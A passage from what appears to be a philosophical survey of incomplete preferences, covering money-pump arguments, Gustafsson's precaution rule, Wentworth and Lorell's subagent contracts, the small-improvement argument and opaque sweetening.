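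An expectation may be enough to avoid paying in practice, and it does not have to be a certainty. Take the agent that is undecided between two rankings, on which the orange is worth $5 less or $5 more than the apple. It plans to keep its apple, but there is a probability e that it will give in at the fourth offer and pay a dollar for the orange. Assume that it follows its plan until then. Counting the free apple as zero, refusing the first offer is worth

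−6e on one ranking and 4e on the other,

in dollars. Paying for its own apple at the first offer is worth −1 on both. Refusing is therefore better on both rankings if e is less than 1/6. An agent that sticks to its plan more than five times out of six prefers to refuse, although nothing requires it to stick to the plan.

Gustafsson's rule of precaution would still require this agent to pay. It is easier to believe that the conservative approach is permitted than that it is required, but a defender of incomplete preferences who makes only the weaker claim has to reject the rule on other grounds, while one who makes the stronger claim does not need to reject it.

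### Does separability beg the question?

Gustafsson supports separability by saying that only the agent's preference between the options it still has should guide its choice. This is persuasive when the agent has such a preference. If Mr. S. prefers C to A, his earlier plan to keep A looks like a poor reason to decline C. But at the fourth offer of the Precaution Money Pump, the agent has no preference between its remaining options, so the principle gives it no guidance.

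Verbeek explains that someone whose preferences meet the standard requirements, including completeness and stability, can take what they most prefer at each point and be sure of getting what they wanted at the start. They therefore lose nothing by ignoring the past, whereas an agent with incomplete preferences who ignores it can lose a dollar. If separability seems obvious, that may be because most familiar examples involve people who don't need to consider their past.

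Gustafsson's argument for completeness is meant to convince people who defend preference gaps, but it relies on separability, which they have a reason to doubt that other people lack. It would still be too strong to say that the argument assumes its conclusion, because separability alone does not rule out gaps. An agent that tosses a coin whenever it has no preference obeys separability and has gaps.

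The strict form of the conflict appears in three decision trees with the same outcomes: the apple (A), the orange (B) and the apple less a dollar (A−). The economist Peter Hammond combined separability with a "consequentialist" requirement that only the available outcomes should matter, so if two trees offer the same outcomes, the same ones should be permissible in both. An agent with a preferential gap cannot satisfy both principles.

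1. In one tree, the agent takes B now or goes on to a choice between A and A−. It would never choose A− over A, so it cannot end up with A−.
2. In another, it takes A− now or goes on to a choice between A and B. By Hammond's requirement it may not take A− here either. So it goes on, and since it has no preference between the fruits, it may end up with B.
3. In the single-souring tree, it takes A now or goes on to a choice between B and A−. By the same requirement it may end up with B here, so it may go on. But by separability it may then choose A−, which step 1 ruled out.

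Hammond concluded that an agent's choices should reflect a complete ranking. A defender of incomplete preferences can instead give up one of the two principles, separability or the requirement about outcomes. Precautionary backward induction drops the requirement about outcomes. Under this rule, the agent must keep its apple in the single-souring tree but may end up with either fruit in the second tree. DSM drops separability and allows either fruit, and nothing else, in all three trees.

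McClennen's three conditions, as Verbeek words them, are slightly weaker, and an agent with preferential gaps can meet them all in trees without chance nodes. An acceptable plan stays acceptable as the agent carries it out, but A−, which was unacceptable at the start, becomes acceptable too. Verbeek reports that only agents with orthodox preferences satisfy all three conditions, but this holds only if dynamic consistency also forbids rejected plans from becoming acceptable later. An agent with gaps therefore has a milder problem than the one resolute choice was invented to solve, because it only has to avoid adopting a plan it had rejected and never has to resist a preference for leaving its plan.

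Rabinowicz (2020), in *Between Sophistication and Resolution*, defends an intermediate position called wise choice. A wise agent rejects separability, since it allows that what is rational later may depend on its earlier plans and on what it did or could have done. It still uses backward induction, and it does not assume that a series of choices is equivalent to a single choice among plans. To predict a later choice, it asks what it now prefers to do on the supposition that it will be in that situation. Rabinowicz was mainly concerned with violations of independence, but an agent with a gap in its preferences could reason in the same way if, supposing that it had passed up a free orange, it would rather keep its apple than pay for an orange. Rabinowicz adds that redescribing the options can sometimes turn wise choice back into sophisticated choice, though this has drawbacks and limits.

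Some philosophers would reject all of this because they think what it is rational to do now does not depend on the past. Brian Hedden defends such a view, which he calls time-slice rationality. On this view, what someone should rationally do at a time depends only on their mental states at that time, and their earlier selves have no more authority over them than other people do. Time-slice rationality does not imply separability, though it seems to support it. An agent that remembers the free orange, or still intends to keep its apple, has that memory or intention now, so what it should rationally do may differ from what the stranger at the stall, who has neither, should do.

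Defenders of the money-pump argument also cannot easily rely on Hedden. He denies that people are necessarily irrational when their choices add up to a predictable loss, because they never have the whole series as an option at any one time. Gustafsson's case for precaution starts from the premise that buying back the apple violates a requirement of rationality, but someone who accepts Hedden's point has no reason to believe that premise.

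## Whether an agent gains by filling its preference gaps in advance

An agent with preference gaps can avoid losses by following DSM, but it must then remember which options it has given up. It could instead fill the gaps before any offers arrive by committing to a ranking of the options. *Why Not Subagents?* argues that this commitment makes the agent better off even by its original preferences, and that capable agents will therefore tend to make it.

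### Strong incompleteness

The argument applies to preferences that Wentworth and Lorell call strongly incomplete, meaning that the agent prefers some option Y to another option X but has no preference between a third option, Z, and either of them. Any gap in Gustafsson's sense produces this pattern, because one of the two options can be made somewhat worse without giving the agent a preference between them.

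If an agent's preferences don't contain this pattern, a utility function can represent them. Wentworth and Lorell show this by grouping options between which the agent has no preference. Suppose X and X′ are in the same group, and the agent prefers X to some option Y outside it. The agent must have a preference between X′ and Y, or these three options would form the pattern. It cannot prefer Y to X′, because by transitivity it would then prefer X to X′. So it prefers X′ to Y. The groups therefore form a single ranking, and numbering them in order gives a utility function.

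### The pizza contract

John and David, who share a pizza, can each veto a trade. *Why Not Subagents?* gives them these utilities, with plain cheese worth 0 to both:

| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| David | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| John | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Suppose John and David start with cheese and will get two offers, each equally likely to be mushroom, pepperoni or anchovy. They accept the first offer, whatever it is. If they then hold mushroom, they will accept pepperoni, but John will veto anchovy. If they hold anchovy, David will veto pepperoni. They end up with mushroom with probability 2/9, pepperoni with probability 4/9 and anchovy with probability 3/9.

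Before the first offer, John and David could sign a contract in which John agrees not to veto a trade from mushroom to anchovy, and David agrees not to veto a trade from anchovy to pepperoni. Each of these trades comes up with probability 1/9, so the chance of ending up with anchovy stays the same. The chance of mushroom falls to 1/9 and the chance of pepperoni rises to 5/9. Expected utility rises from 19/9 to 20/9 for both.

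The contract can be a bad deal for David if pepperoni offers are more common. Suppose the second offer is pepperoni with probability 3/5, and mushroom or anchovy with probability 1/5 each. David then gives up anchovy more often than he gains it. Wentworth and Lorell's solution is to use a random draw when the contract is signed to decide whether David has to give up his veto.

| Arrangement | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | David's expected utility | John's expected utility |
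|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 2/15 | 8/15 | 5/15 | 33/15 | 33/15 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 1/15 | 11/15 | 3/15 | 32/15 | 38/15 |
| John gives up his veto, and David gives up his with probability 1/3 | 1/15 | 9/15 | 5/15 | 34/15 | 34/15 |

Whatever the draw, their joint preferences are no longer strongly incomplete. If David gives up his veto, they rank pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom third. If he keeps it, they have no preference between pepperoni and anchovy but prefer both to mushroom. A utility function can represent these preferences by giving pepperoni and anchovy the same number.

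The method is meant to work for any strongly incomplete preferences. The chance of anchovy rises continuously with the probability that John gives up his veto and falls continuously with the probability that David gives up his, so some pair of probabilities leaves the chance of anchovy unchanged. With that pair, the contract only moves probability from mushroom to pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that strongly incomplete preferences are unstable, and that an agent whose strategy is not dominated must maximize a utility function. They apply this to both single agents and groups. They also suggest that anyone who found a group with such preferences could take a share of the gains for arranging the contract.

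One commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* objected that a randomized contract can still miss gains. If pepperoni offers are three times as common as anchovy offers, the two subagents will refuse to trade anchovy for pepperoni two times out of three. Wentworth replied that the contract doesn't have to be the best one, because any improvement shows that the original preferences led to a dominated strategy.

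### What the contract improves on

The contract improves on one particular rule, which is to trade only for what one strictly prefers. In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley argues that the example depends on this rule. Caprice already requires an agent to accept the anchovy if it knows pepperoni will come next.

Thornley argues that an agent that sees the later offers coming can avoid dominated strategies without changing its preferences. An agent that doesn't see them coming won't notice that it has missed anything, so it has no reason to change its preferences either. Wentworth and Lorell had already noticed that John and David, in their example, think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. They suggest that this could describe a designer, or a process such as evolution, that sets the preferences of a short-sighted agent beforehand. Thornley accepts that such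 a designer could gain, but he denies that this gives agents a reason to complete their own preferences.

He also doubts that the designer always gains. Suppose a myopic agent will choose between A and B, and cannot tell which of two trees it is in. In the first, choosing B would lead to an offer of A+, so choosing A is a mistake. In the second, choosing A would lead to an offer of B+, so choosing B is a mistake. If the trees are equally likely and the agent chooses A with probability p, its chance of a mistake is

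0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5,

whatever p is. Giving it a preference between A and B therefore doesn't help. If the first tree has probability 0.6, making the agent always choose B cuts the chance of a mistake to 0.4, but only foresight can cut it further.

This example depends on the agent being in the same position in both trees. Suppose instead that it starts with A in the first tree and B in the second, and refuses to trade by default. It then misses the gain in both. If the designer makes it rank A+ above B and B above A, it will get A+ in the first tree and still keep B in the second. The designer gains in the first tree and loses nothing in the second, so Wentworth and Lorell's result holds for agents that refuse trades by default and can't look ahead.

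The contract also requires David and John to agree somewhat about how common each offer will be. With the utilities above, David gains from the contract only if the trade from anchovy to pepperoni happens less than twice as often as the trade from mushroom to anchovy. John gains only if the trade to pepperoni happens more than half as often as the trade to anchovy. If David's estimate of the ratio of pepperoni offers to anchovy offers is at least four times John's, no pair of probabilities will attract them both. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that David and John might then make bets or buy insurance. A single agent with one set of beliefs does not have this problem.

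### What a DSM agent could still gain

Wentworth objected that small decision trees make it easy to overlook how rarely an agent knows which trades will come up. Thornley replied that the agent can treat uncertain offers as lotteries, and the example with two random pizza offers is a simple test of that reply.

If a single agent has John's and David's utilities as its two utility functions, vetoing both disputed trades is worth 19/9 on each function, and accepting both is worth 20/9. DSM compares whole plans, so it excludes the plan to veto both. The agent may plan to accept both trades and get everything the contract offered. It may also plan to accept only one, since either plan is worth 21/9 on one function and 18/9 on the other.

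Petersen argues more generally that if the theorems about DSM hold, no other plan is better by the agent's own preferences, so there should be no commitment that the agent prefers to what it would do anyway. Petersen asked Wentworth for an example of such a commitment. The theorems do not limit the size of the decision tree, so it is not enough to reply that realistic trees are larger. It also follows that the agent would not pay even a cent to have its gaps filled, because it could make the same trades without paying.

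However, as in the tree where a coin toss came before the choice of fruit, the agent has to settle on a plan in advance. If it waits, it may refuse anchovy when it holds mushroom, and refuse pepperoni when it holds anchovy. Each refusal fits a permitted plan, but an agent that would make both is following the plan to veto both trades. It would gain 1/9 on each utility function by committing to a plan in advance, and it can do so without changing its preferences.

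A forgetful agent can also gain from filling its preference gap in advance. In the single-souring tree, a DSM agent that tosses coins and has a probability f of forgetting its apple takes the loss with probability f/4. It could instead choose a ranking at random beforehand, putting the orange first with probability 1/2 − f/4 and the apple first otherwise. It would then be as likely to end up with the orange as before, but would never take the loss. Wentworth and Lorell's method works here because an agent with a complete ranking doesn't need the memory that DSM requires.

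Wentworth also pointed out that the agent never actively prefers to keep its gaps in Thornley's examples. Thornley concedes this in his comments on *Why Not Subagents?* and calls it a serious limitation. An agent that prefers X to Y has a reason not to reverse that preference, because it would then choose Y over X. But if it has a gap between X and Y and comes to prefer X, it will choose X, which it doesn't object to now. Thornley mentions an argument by Tim L. Williamson that filling a gap often leads the agent to choose between other options in ways that look bad from its current perspective, but the short version of the argument did not convince him. So a DSM agent that keeps to a plan has no reason to fill its gaps, but it may have no reason to keep them either.

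### A complete agent in disguise?

If an agent with preference gaps never takes a sure loss, perhaps it is just an agent with complete preferences, described differently. Suppose a DSM agent swaps its apple for the orange and then refuses to buy the apple back. An agent that liked oranges better would do the same. If we look only at the final outcome of one series of choices, we can always find a utility function that ranks that outcome first. This is true even when the agent takes a roundabout route, because a utility maximizer can also give something up and take it back.

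But this is true of any agent, even one that pays a dollar for its own apple, since we could assign the highest utility to having the apple and a dollar less. To tell whether a ranking describes an agent's preferences, we have to check whether it also predicts what the agent would do in other situations.

Petersen tests this with two sets of options, {A, A+, B} and {A+, B, B+}. The agent prefers A+ to A and B+ to B, but has a preference gap between either version of A and either version of B. It chooses by maximality.

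| Options | What the agent may choose | What a ranking with A+ ∼ B allows |
|---|---|---|
| A, A+, B | A+ or B | A+ or B |
| A+, B, B+ | A+ or B+ | B+ only |

A complete ranking can allow both A+ and B to be chosen from the first set only if they rank as equally good. But B+ is better than B, so B+ must rank above A+, and an agent that follows this ranking will always choose B+ from the second set. An agent that tosses a coin will choose A+ about half the time, and the chance that it never chooses A+ in ten separate choices is less than one in a thousand.

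The same thing can happen within a single tree. In another of Petersen's examples, an agent chooses between A and B+, then between A+ and B, and keeps both of the things it chooses. Let A be an apple and B an orange, and suppose that a sweetening adds a dollar. The agent can end up with:

- two apples and a dollar;
- two oranges and a dollar;
- an apple, an orange and two dollars;
- an apple and an orange, with no money.

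DSM excludes only the last of these, because the agent could have had the same fruit and two dollars. Now consider an agent with complete preferences that values an apple at a dollars and an orange at o dollars, however much fruit it has. For it to be willing to end up with any of the first three, they must all have the same value:

2a + 1 = 2o + 1 = a + o + 2.

The first equation requires a = o, but then the third bundle is worth a dollar more than the other two. So no such agent has all three options open to it, although for each bundle there is an agent that would choose it.

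### After the plan is fixed

This kind of answer did not satisfy Wentworth. As he understands it, a DSM agent somehow picks one of several permitted plans at the start and from then on behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. He thinks this only moves the completion of its preferences to the first moment, even though nobody could have predicted which plan it would pick.

Petersen replies that a permitted choice differs from a required one, and illustrates this with a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it did not prefer the hay when it set off. If it faced the same choice again, it might walk to the water.

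They are partly talking about different things. Wentworth asks whether the agent will keep turning down costly chances to switch between two kinds of outcome, because the shutdown proposal depends on this. The completeness axiom concerns what the agent prefers, which includes how it would choose in situations that never arise. So the mule violates the axiom even while it is walking towards the hay. A defender of preference gaps can therefore accept Wentworth's description of the agent's behaviour within a decision tree and still use DSM as a counterexample to the claim that only agents with complete preferences can avoid exploitation.

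Wentworth's worry is harder to answer when offers come as a surprise. Suppose an agent chooses an orange over an apple, thinking it will have no other choice to make, and then learns that it can pay a dollar to swap the orange for the apple. If it takes account of the apple it turned down, it must keep the orange, even though it had no preference between the orange and the apple less a dollar. The more options it has turned down, the more often its past choices will constrain it in this way. Thornley says that an agent following his original policy will act as if its preferences were complete once it has turned down something it prefers to at least one option in every pair with a gap between them. He adds that this might take a very long time or never happen.

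*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proves some limits on this effect in trees without chance nodes. If the new offers lead only to outcomes that were already available, the agent keeps all the freedom it had. If they lead to new outcomes, and both preference and comparability are transitive, the agent can always choose freely between the best outcomes of each comparable kind. But comparability is often not transitive. Someone may be unable to compare a Fabergé egg with a wedding album and still prefer the egg with a million dollars to either. The egg with the money is then comparable to both the egg alone and the album, although those two are not comparable to each other. The second result does not cover cases like this, where adding enough money to one option makes it preferable to the other.

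A different objection is that an agent with complete preferences would be simpler to build. One commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* argued that an agent with gaps lacks only a function to break ties between options it is already close to indifferent between, and that it hardly matters which function we add. A related argument is that anyone who can build an agent that follows DSM could just as easily build one with complete preferences, which would not need the rule.

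A complete agent does not have to remember what it has given up, but the choice of tie-breaking function matters a good deal, because an agent with a gap may be far from indifferent. Suppose it is undecided between two rankings, one on which an orange is worth $5 more than an apple and one on which it is worth $5 less. If the first ranking fills the gap, the agent will pay up to $5 to exchange an apple for an orange, whereas the second would make it pay up to $5 for the reverse exchange. A complete agent may also be easier to build, but that would not make an agent with gaps any easier to exploit.

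## The case for allowing preference gaps

Doubts about completeness are older than the money pumps against preference gaps. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) developed a counterpart to standard utility theory that drops the axiom. He thought completeness was perhaps the most questionable of the axioms. Like the others, it is inaccurate as a description of real people, but unlike them, he found it hard to accept even as an ideal.

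In one of his examples, which Gustafsson retells, someone prefers tea to cocoa and cocoa to coffee. They can have cocoa, or a lottery that gives them coffee with probability p and tea otherwise. They prefer the lottery if p is very low and cocoa if p is very high. Suppose their preferences fit expected utility theory, with utilities of 10 for tea, 6 for cocoa and 0 for coffee. The lottery is then worth 10(1 − p), so they are indifferent at exactly p = 0.4, but prefer the lottery at 0.399 and cocoa at 0.401. Someone with incomplete preferences needs no such exact point. For example, they might prefer neither option when p is between 0.3 and 0.5, and it is not obvious why that would be irrational.

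### Law or music

The most influential argument for preference gaps is the small-improvement argument. Joseph Raz imagined someone who could succeed either as a lawyer (L) or as a clarinettist (M). Let L+ be the legal career with a slightly higher salary. Stated in terms of preferences, the argument runs as follows.

1. The person prefers neither L nor M to the other.
2. They prefer L+ to L.
3. They do not prefer L+ to M.
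4. If they were indifferent between L and M, they would prefer L+ to M.
5. So, by 3 and 4, they are not indifferent between L and M.
6. So, by 1 and 5, they have a preference gap between L and M.

The first three premises describe a person who seems reasonable. The fourth follows from the second if weak preference is transitive. Ruth Chang gave the argument its name, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces it to the 1950s, when Leonard Savage hinted at it and Duncan Luce published a version that he credited to Howard Raiffa.

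In *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, Raleigh points out that the argument also works in reverse. If we assume completeness instead of transitivity, the first premise implies that the person is indifferent between L and M. Since they prefer L+ to L but not to M, transitivity fails. The careers example therefore shows only that the first three premises, transitivity and completeness cannot all be true. Raleigh cites an experiment by Messerli and Reuter which suggests that most people would violate transitivity in such cases. Raleigh is weakly inclined to keep transitivity, but thinks the small-improvement argument gives no reason to do so.

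The reversal would not protect the person from exploitation. Someone who starts with L+ could move to M and then to L without going against a preference, whether we call their attitude to M a gap or indifference. Gustafsson would call it a gap, because it persists when the salary is cut.

van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2024), in *Small amendment arguments*, show that improvements are not essential. A small worsening works too, and so does a small change to which the person is indifferent. Their example of a neutral change is a music lover with no preference between a 1966 performance of *Tristan und Isolde* and Bob Dylan's first Amsterdam concert of 2009. She is indifferent between that concert and Dylan's second one, but she prefers the second to the opera because of one song. Each argument needs a different part of transitivity:

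| Change to X | What the person reports about Y | Part of transitivity needed |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement, X+ | They do not prefer X+ to Y | If P ≻ Q and Q ∼ R, then P ≻ R |
| Worsening, X− | They do not prefer Y to X− | If P ∼ Q and Q ≻ R, then P ≻ R |
| Neutral change, X′ | They prefer X′ to Y, or Y to X′ | If P ∼ Q and Q ∼ R, then P ∼ R |

They also prove that a weaker premise is enough to show a gap somewhere. Suppose the person's preferences are Suzumura consistent, meaning that no cycle of weak preferences contains a strict one. If the person were indifferent between L and M and between M and L+, the cycle L ≿ M ≿ L+ ≻ L would violate this condition. Preferring M to L+ would also create a cycle that violates it. So the person has a gap between M and at least one of the legal careers, though we may not know which.

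van Hees and colleagues do not conclude that the person must have a gap. The careers are also compatible with complete preferences that contain no strict cycle, and such preferences always leave at least one option that is at least as preferred as every other. They argue that small amendments may raise a problem for rational choice only if the preferences are complete, because incomplete ones can be Suzumura consistent and so avoid money pumps. This is too optimistic about gaps, since the person with the apple and the orange has Suzumura consistent preferences and may still buy back the apple. But there is a real difference between the two cases. A person who is indifferent at both steps from L+ to M to L finds each new career at least as good as the last, whereas a person with gaps never makes that judgment.

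### Four readings of a hard choice

Raz holds that the two careers are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. He also argues that some valuable things depend on our refusing to make comparisons. Most people would be indignant if someone offered them money to leave their spouse for a month. On Raz's view, they think that companionship and money cannot be compared, not that companionship is worth more, and someone who does not think this is not capable of that kind of companionship. If he is right, a person who filled this gap would lose something of value. Chang objects that this makes incomparability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in.

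In *The possibility of parity*, Chang (2002) defends the view that options like these are comparable by a fourth relation, being on a par. The small-improvement argument shows only that the usual three relations do not hold. To argue that another one does, Chang compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo using a series of imagined sculptors. The series starts with Michelangelo, and each sculptor is slightly less creative than the one before. The last is clearly less creative than Mozart, and so comparable with him. Chang thinks that such a small difference between neighbors in the series cannot make one comparable with Mozart and the other not, so every sculptor in it, including Michelangelo, is comparable with Mozart.

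Arguments of this form are risky. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap of sand into something else, but removing enough grains does. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that Chang's argument relies on the vagueness of "comparable" just as the heap argument relies on the vagueness of "heap". Boot holds that the small-improvement argument supports Raz's incomparability rather than parity. The choice between parity and incomparability doesn't matter for the completeness axiom, because on both views neither career need be at least as preferred as the other.

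It matters whether the argument concerns value or preference. Rabinowicz suggests that two things are on a par when it is permissible to prefer either one to the other. One person may then prefer law and another music, without either having a preference gap. Parity shows that gaps can be rational only if we add that it is also permissible to have no preference.

John Broome thinks such cases are vague. A man with a little hair may be neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting his hairs would not settle it. Likewise, it may be indeterminate whether law is better than music, worse or equally good. It would then be neither true nor false that law is better, whereas Raz and Chang say it is false. Nicolas Espinoza argued in *The small improvement argument* (2008) that the argument cannot distinguish incomparability from this kind of indeterminacy. Chang agrees that the argument alone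 is consistent with vagueness, but thinks the careers differ from baldness in another way. If we stipulate that a borderline man counts as bald, nothing is left to find out, but a stipulation about the careers would leave open how they really compare. Broome also argues, more ambitiously, that vagueness rules out incomparability, but this argument depends on a principle to which several philosophers have offered counterexamples.

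A fourth possibility is that people have complete preferences but do not know what they are. Donald Regan argues that a fully rational person would never accept the first three premises and would say only that they were uncertain how the careers compare. *Constructive Decision Theory* (Blume, Easley and Halpern, 2018) presents a theory that does not require completeness. It similarly suggests that a person with several utility functions may lack confidence in their own tastes, perhaps because they have not had time to think them through.

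Ignorance of their own preferences explains why someone cannot say whether they prefer a career in law or music, but it explains less well why a higher salary in law makes no difference. If they think law is equally likely to be worth $50,000 more to them than music or $50,000 less, the expected difference is zero, so an extra $1,000 for law should be enough to make them choose it. If it isn't, they are not treating their preferences like other things they are uncertain about. A defender of completeness can reply that they are mistaken not to do so.

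### Indeterminacy and the argument for transitivity

In *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, Gustafsson (2016) argues that the money-pump argument for transitivity fails if rational preferences may be incomplete, but works if they must be complete and may be indeterminate.

The tenant who prefers flat A to flat B, and flat B to flat C, can illustrate the difference. Suppose first that the tenant's preferences are complete but not transitive. The tenant then either prefers C to A, which makes a cycle, or is indifferent between them. In the second case, let A− be flat A at a slightly higher rent. If the increase is small enough, the tenant still prefers A− to B. On Gustafsson's assumption that any souring breaks an indifference, the tenant now prefers C to A−. This gives

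A− ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A−,

and the pump that made Mr. S. pay for his own professorship works on the tenant too. If the tenant instead has a gap between A and C, the higher rent need not create a preference for C, so there is no cycle to exploit.

Suppose that the tenant's attitude to A and C is indeterminate. A common way to treat vagueness is to consider every acceptable way of making the vague attitude precise. On each one, the tenant's preferences are complete, so they contain a cycle or lead to one unless the tenant prefers A to C. A rational tenant must therefore prefer A to C on all of them, so the preference is not indeterminate.

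The same method gives a different diagnosis of the person who swaps an apple for an orange and then buys the apple back. However the person's preferences are made precise, at least one of the trades goes against them, because no complete and transitive ranking supports both. It may be indeterminate which trade that is. If the person instead has a preference gap, neither trade goes against their preferences.

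Gustafsson's result also creates a difficulty for defenders of gaps. The small-improvement argument uses transitivity to show that preferences may be incomplete, but if incomplete preferences are allowed, the money-pump argument no longer supports transitivity. Defenders must therefore either find another reason to accept transitivity or rely on the weaker premise of Suzumura consistency. They can defend that premise even if gaps are allowed, because an agent that violates it can trade its way to something worse while finding each new thing at least as good as the last.

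### What choices reveal

Economists who equate preference with choice can object that the person will eventually become either a lawyer or a clarinettist, and thereby reveal a preference. Isaac Levi thought this objection begs the question by assuming completeness. Even if each choice does reveal a weak preference, the person's preferences may be complete but not transitive. This happens if the person would choose L over M one day and M over L+ the next, but always L+ over L. Michael Mandler made the general point in a 2001 chapter titled "Rationality Implies Completeness or Transitivity but Not Both."

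Another common objection to completeness is that nobody could rank every pair of options. Gustafsson replies that nobody has to, since a preference is only a disposition to rank options if one compared them. He compares this to a pocket calculator, which can add any two numbers without storing every sum. This is a good answer to the worry about limited minds, but the person choosing a career has already compared the options and still has no ranking.

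### From exploitable to irrational

Even if the Precaution Money Pump can force an agent with preference gaps to pay for its own apple, showing that the gaps are irrational requires a further premise. Gustafsson's is the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability, which holds that preferences are irrational in every situation if they would force a violation of rationality in even one possible situation. The principle rests on the idea that whether someone is rational can't depend on luck. If two people have the same gap and only one ever meets an exploiter, it would be strange if the other were rational merely because no exploiter came along.

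Critics answer that a possible loss in a contrived situation is a practical disadvantage, not a failure of rationality. Richard Pettigrew points out that an agent may think it is unlikely ever to face such a scheme. Derek Parfit notes that cyclic preferences could also have good effects, and John Halstead notes that bad results need not be a sign of irrationality. For example, an eccentric ruler might fine everyone who prefers apples to oranges, but the fine would not make that preference irrational.

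Gustafsson agrees that incurring a cost does not in itself make someone irrational. The people whom the ruler fines have violated no requirement of rationality. An agent in a money pump, by contrast, knows where its choices lead and pays for something it could have kept by refusing every offer. On this view, the payment is evidence of a fault the agent already had.

Broome doubts that ending up worse off is always a fault. Suppose someone chooses music over law, and later leaves music for a slightly worse legal career. Broome thinks the first decision was also a decision against any worse legal career, so the person should normally stick to music, but may switch if they repudiate the earlier choice. Endorsing both decisions at the same time would be puzzling. Repudiation could excuse someone who swaps an apple for an orange, comes to reject that decision and buys the apple back. The agent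 in the Precaution Money Pump lacks this excuse because they pay at the first offer, before making any choice they could repudiate.

A better reply for defenders of gaps is that a gap, unlike a cycle, involves no conflict between preferences. No ranking can preserve all of Mr. S.'s cyclic preferences, but several complete rankings preserve all the preferences of someone with a gap between an apple and an orange. That person is more like someone with no opinion about tomorrow's weather than like someone who believes both that it will rain and that it will stay dry. A conflict arises only when we add principles such as decision-tree separability and the premises behind precaution. A critic can blame the gap, but a defender can equally conclude that one of these principles is not a requirement of rationality for agents with gaps.

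Johanna Thoma raises a similar objection to money-pump arguments for independence. Thoma argues that they rely on two standards: an agent should pursue whatever prospect it most prefers at each moment, and also do well by its preferences over the prospects open at the start. These standards can conflict for an agent that violates independence. Gustafsson replies that an agent that cannot meet both is irrational, which is what the argument was meant to prove. He adds that the standards never conflict for agents that satisfy expected utility theory. But this shows only that such agents can meet both standards, not that every rational agent must. To show that a preference gap is a fault in itself, a critic would do better with an argument about a single choice, such as a dominance argument.

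## Arguments against preference gaps that need no sequence of trades

An agent can escape a money pump by taking account of options it has given up. This does not help against arguments about a single choice, because the agent has not given anything up yet. These arguments concern what an agent with preference gaps should prefer when it does not know what each option will bring.

### Opaque sweetening

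The best-known case comes from Hare's *Take the sugar* (2010). In a version with fruit, someone tosses a fair coin to decide which of two closed boxes gets an apple and which gets an orange, then adds a dollar to the right-hand box.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left-hand box | Apple | Orange |
| Right-hand box | Orange and $1 | Apple and $1 |

The agent may take one box. It has a gap between the fruits that a dollar does not settle, so it would have no preference between the boxes if it could look inside, however the coin had landed. But it can't look, and the right-hand box offers the same chance of each fruit as the left-hand box, plus a certain dollar. Two principles conflict here:

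- **Stochastic dominance.** An agent must prefer G to H if, for every outcome X, G is at least as likely as H to give something at least as preferred as X, and for some X it is more likely.
- **Statewise maximality.** If an agent may rationally have no preference for G's outcome over H's in any state, it may have no preference for G over H.

Stochastic dominance requires the agent to prefer the right-hand box. Both boxes give it a 1/2 chance of something at least as good as an apple, but only the right-hand box gives it any chance of an apple and a dollar. The same is true of oranges. Statewise maximality allows the agent to have no preference between the boxes.

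The usual definition of stochastic dominance needs correcting when preferences have gaps. Suppose someone prefers one basket of fruit to another only if it has more of one fruit and no less of the other. One gamble gives them two apples, two oranges, or two of each, with equal chances. Another gives them two of each with probability 0.7 and nothing with probability 0.3. The second gamble dominates by the usual definition, even though it is the only one that might leave them with nothing. Jeffrey Sanford Russell's corrected definition requires a way to pair the outcomes of the two gambles, in portions of equal probability, so that the dominant gamble's outcome is at least as preferred in every pair and strictly preferred in some pair. The right-hand box still passes this test, since each fruit with the dollar pairs with the same fruit without it.

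Opaque sweetening does not refute preference gaps, because an agent with gaps can prefer the right-hand box. If the agent has several utility functions, that box is better on all of them. The case is a problem only for defenders of gaps who accept statewise maximality, such as Miriam Schoenfield. Schoenfield objects to requiring people to make choices they know will not get them anything better. Ryan Doody similarly argues in *Parity, prospects, and predominance* (2019) that always choosing the option with the best prospects sometimes means choosing one that is no better than the alternatives and is likely to be worse.

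### An argument for taking the dollar

In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) argue that if gaps are rational at all, an agent with gaps must still prefer the right-hand box. They first respond to the suggestion that the agent may adopt the attitude it knows it would have with full information. Suppose one gamble gives an apple and a dollar on heads and just an apple on tails, and another does the reverse. The agent should be indifferent between them now, even though it knows it will not be indifferent once it sees the coin. Anyone who wants the agent to adopt its fully informed attitude toward the boxes has to explain why it should do so when that attitude is a lack of preference, but not in the coin case.

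They also consider the objection that only final outcomes matter, and that the right-hand box cannot give the agent an outcome it prefers to the contents of the left-hand box. They reply that the reasons for and against an outcome still count even when they do not settle a choice. Whatever favours oranges over apples supports the right-hand box on heads and the left-hand box on tails, so it cancels out, but the dollar supports the right-hand box either way.

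Ignoring every state in which the agent has a gap would lead to trouble. Consider three gambles on three equally likely states, where A+ is an apple and a dollar:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | A+ | B | A |
| Gamble 2 | A | A+ | B |
| Gamble 3 | B | A | A+ |

If the agent counted only states in which it had a strict preference, it would prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2 because of state 1, gamble 2 to gamble 3 because of state 2, and gamble 3 to gamble 1 because of state 3. This cycle refutes a stronger rule than statewise maximality, but Francis and Gustafsson think the same idea about final outcomes would support both rules.

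Their positive argument uses a third outcome, poison, which is worse than either fruit in every respect. They assume that an agent does not care whether it gets the apple on heads and the poison on tails or the other way round, and likewise for the orange. They also assume transitivity and the sure-thing principle, under which an agent comparing two gambles can ignore any state in which both have the same outcome.

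| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | Apple | Orange | Poison |
| Gamble 2 | Poison | Orange | Apple |
| Gamble 3 | Orange | Poison | Apple |
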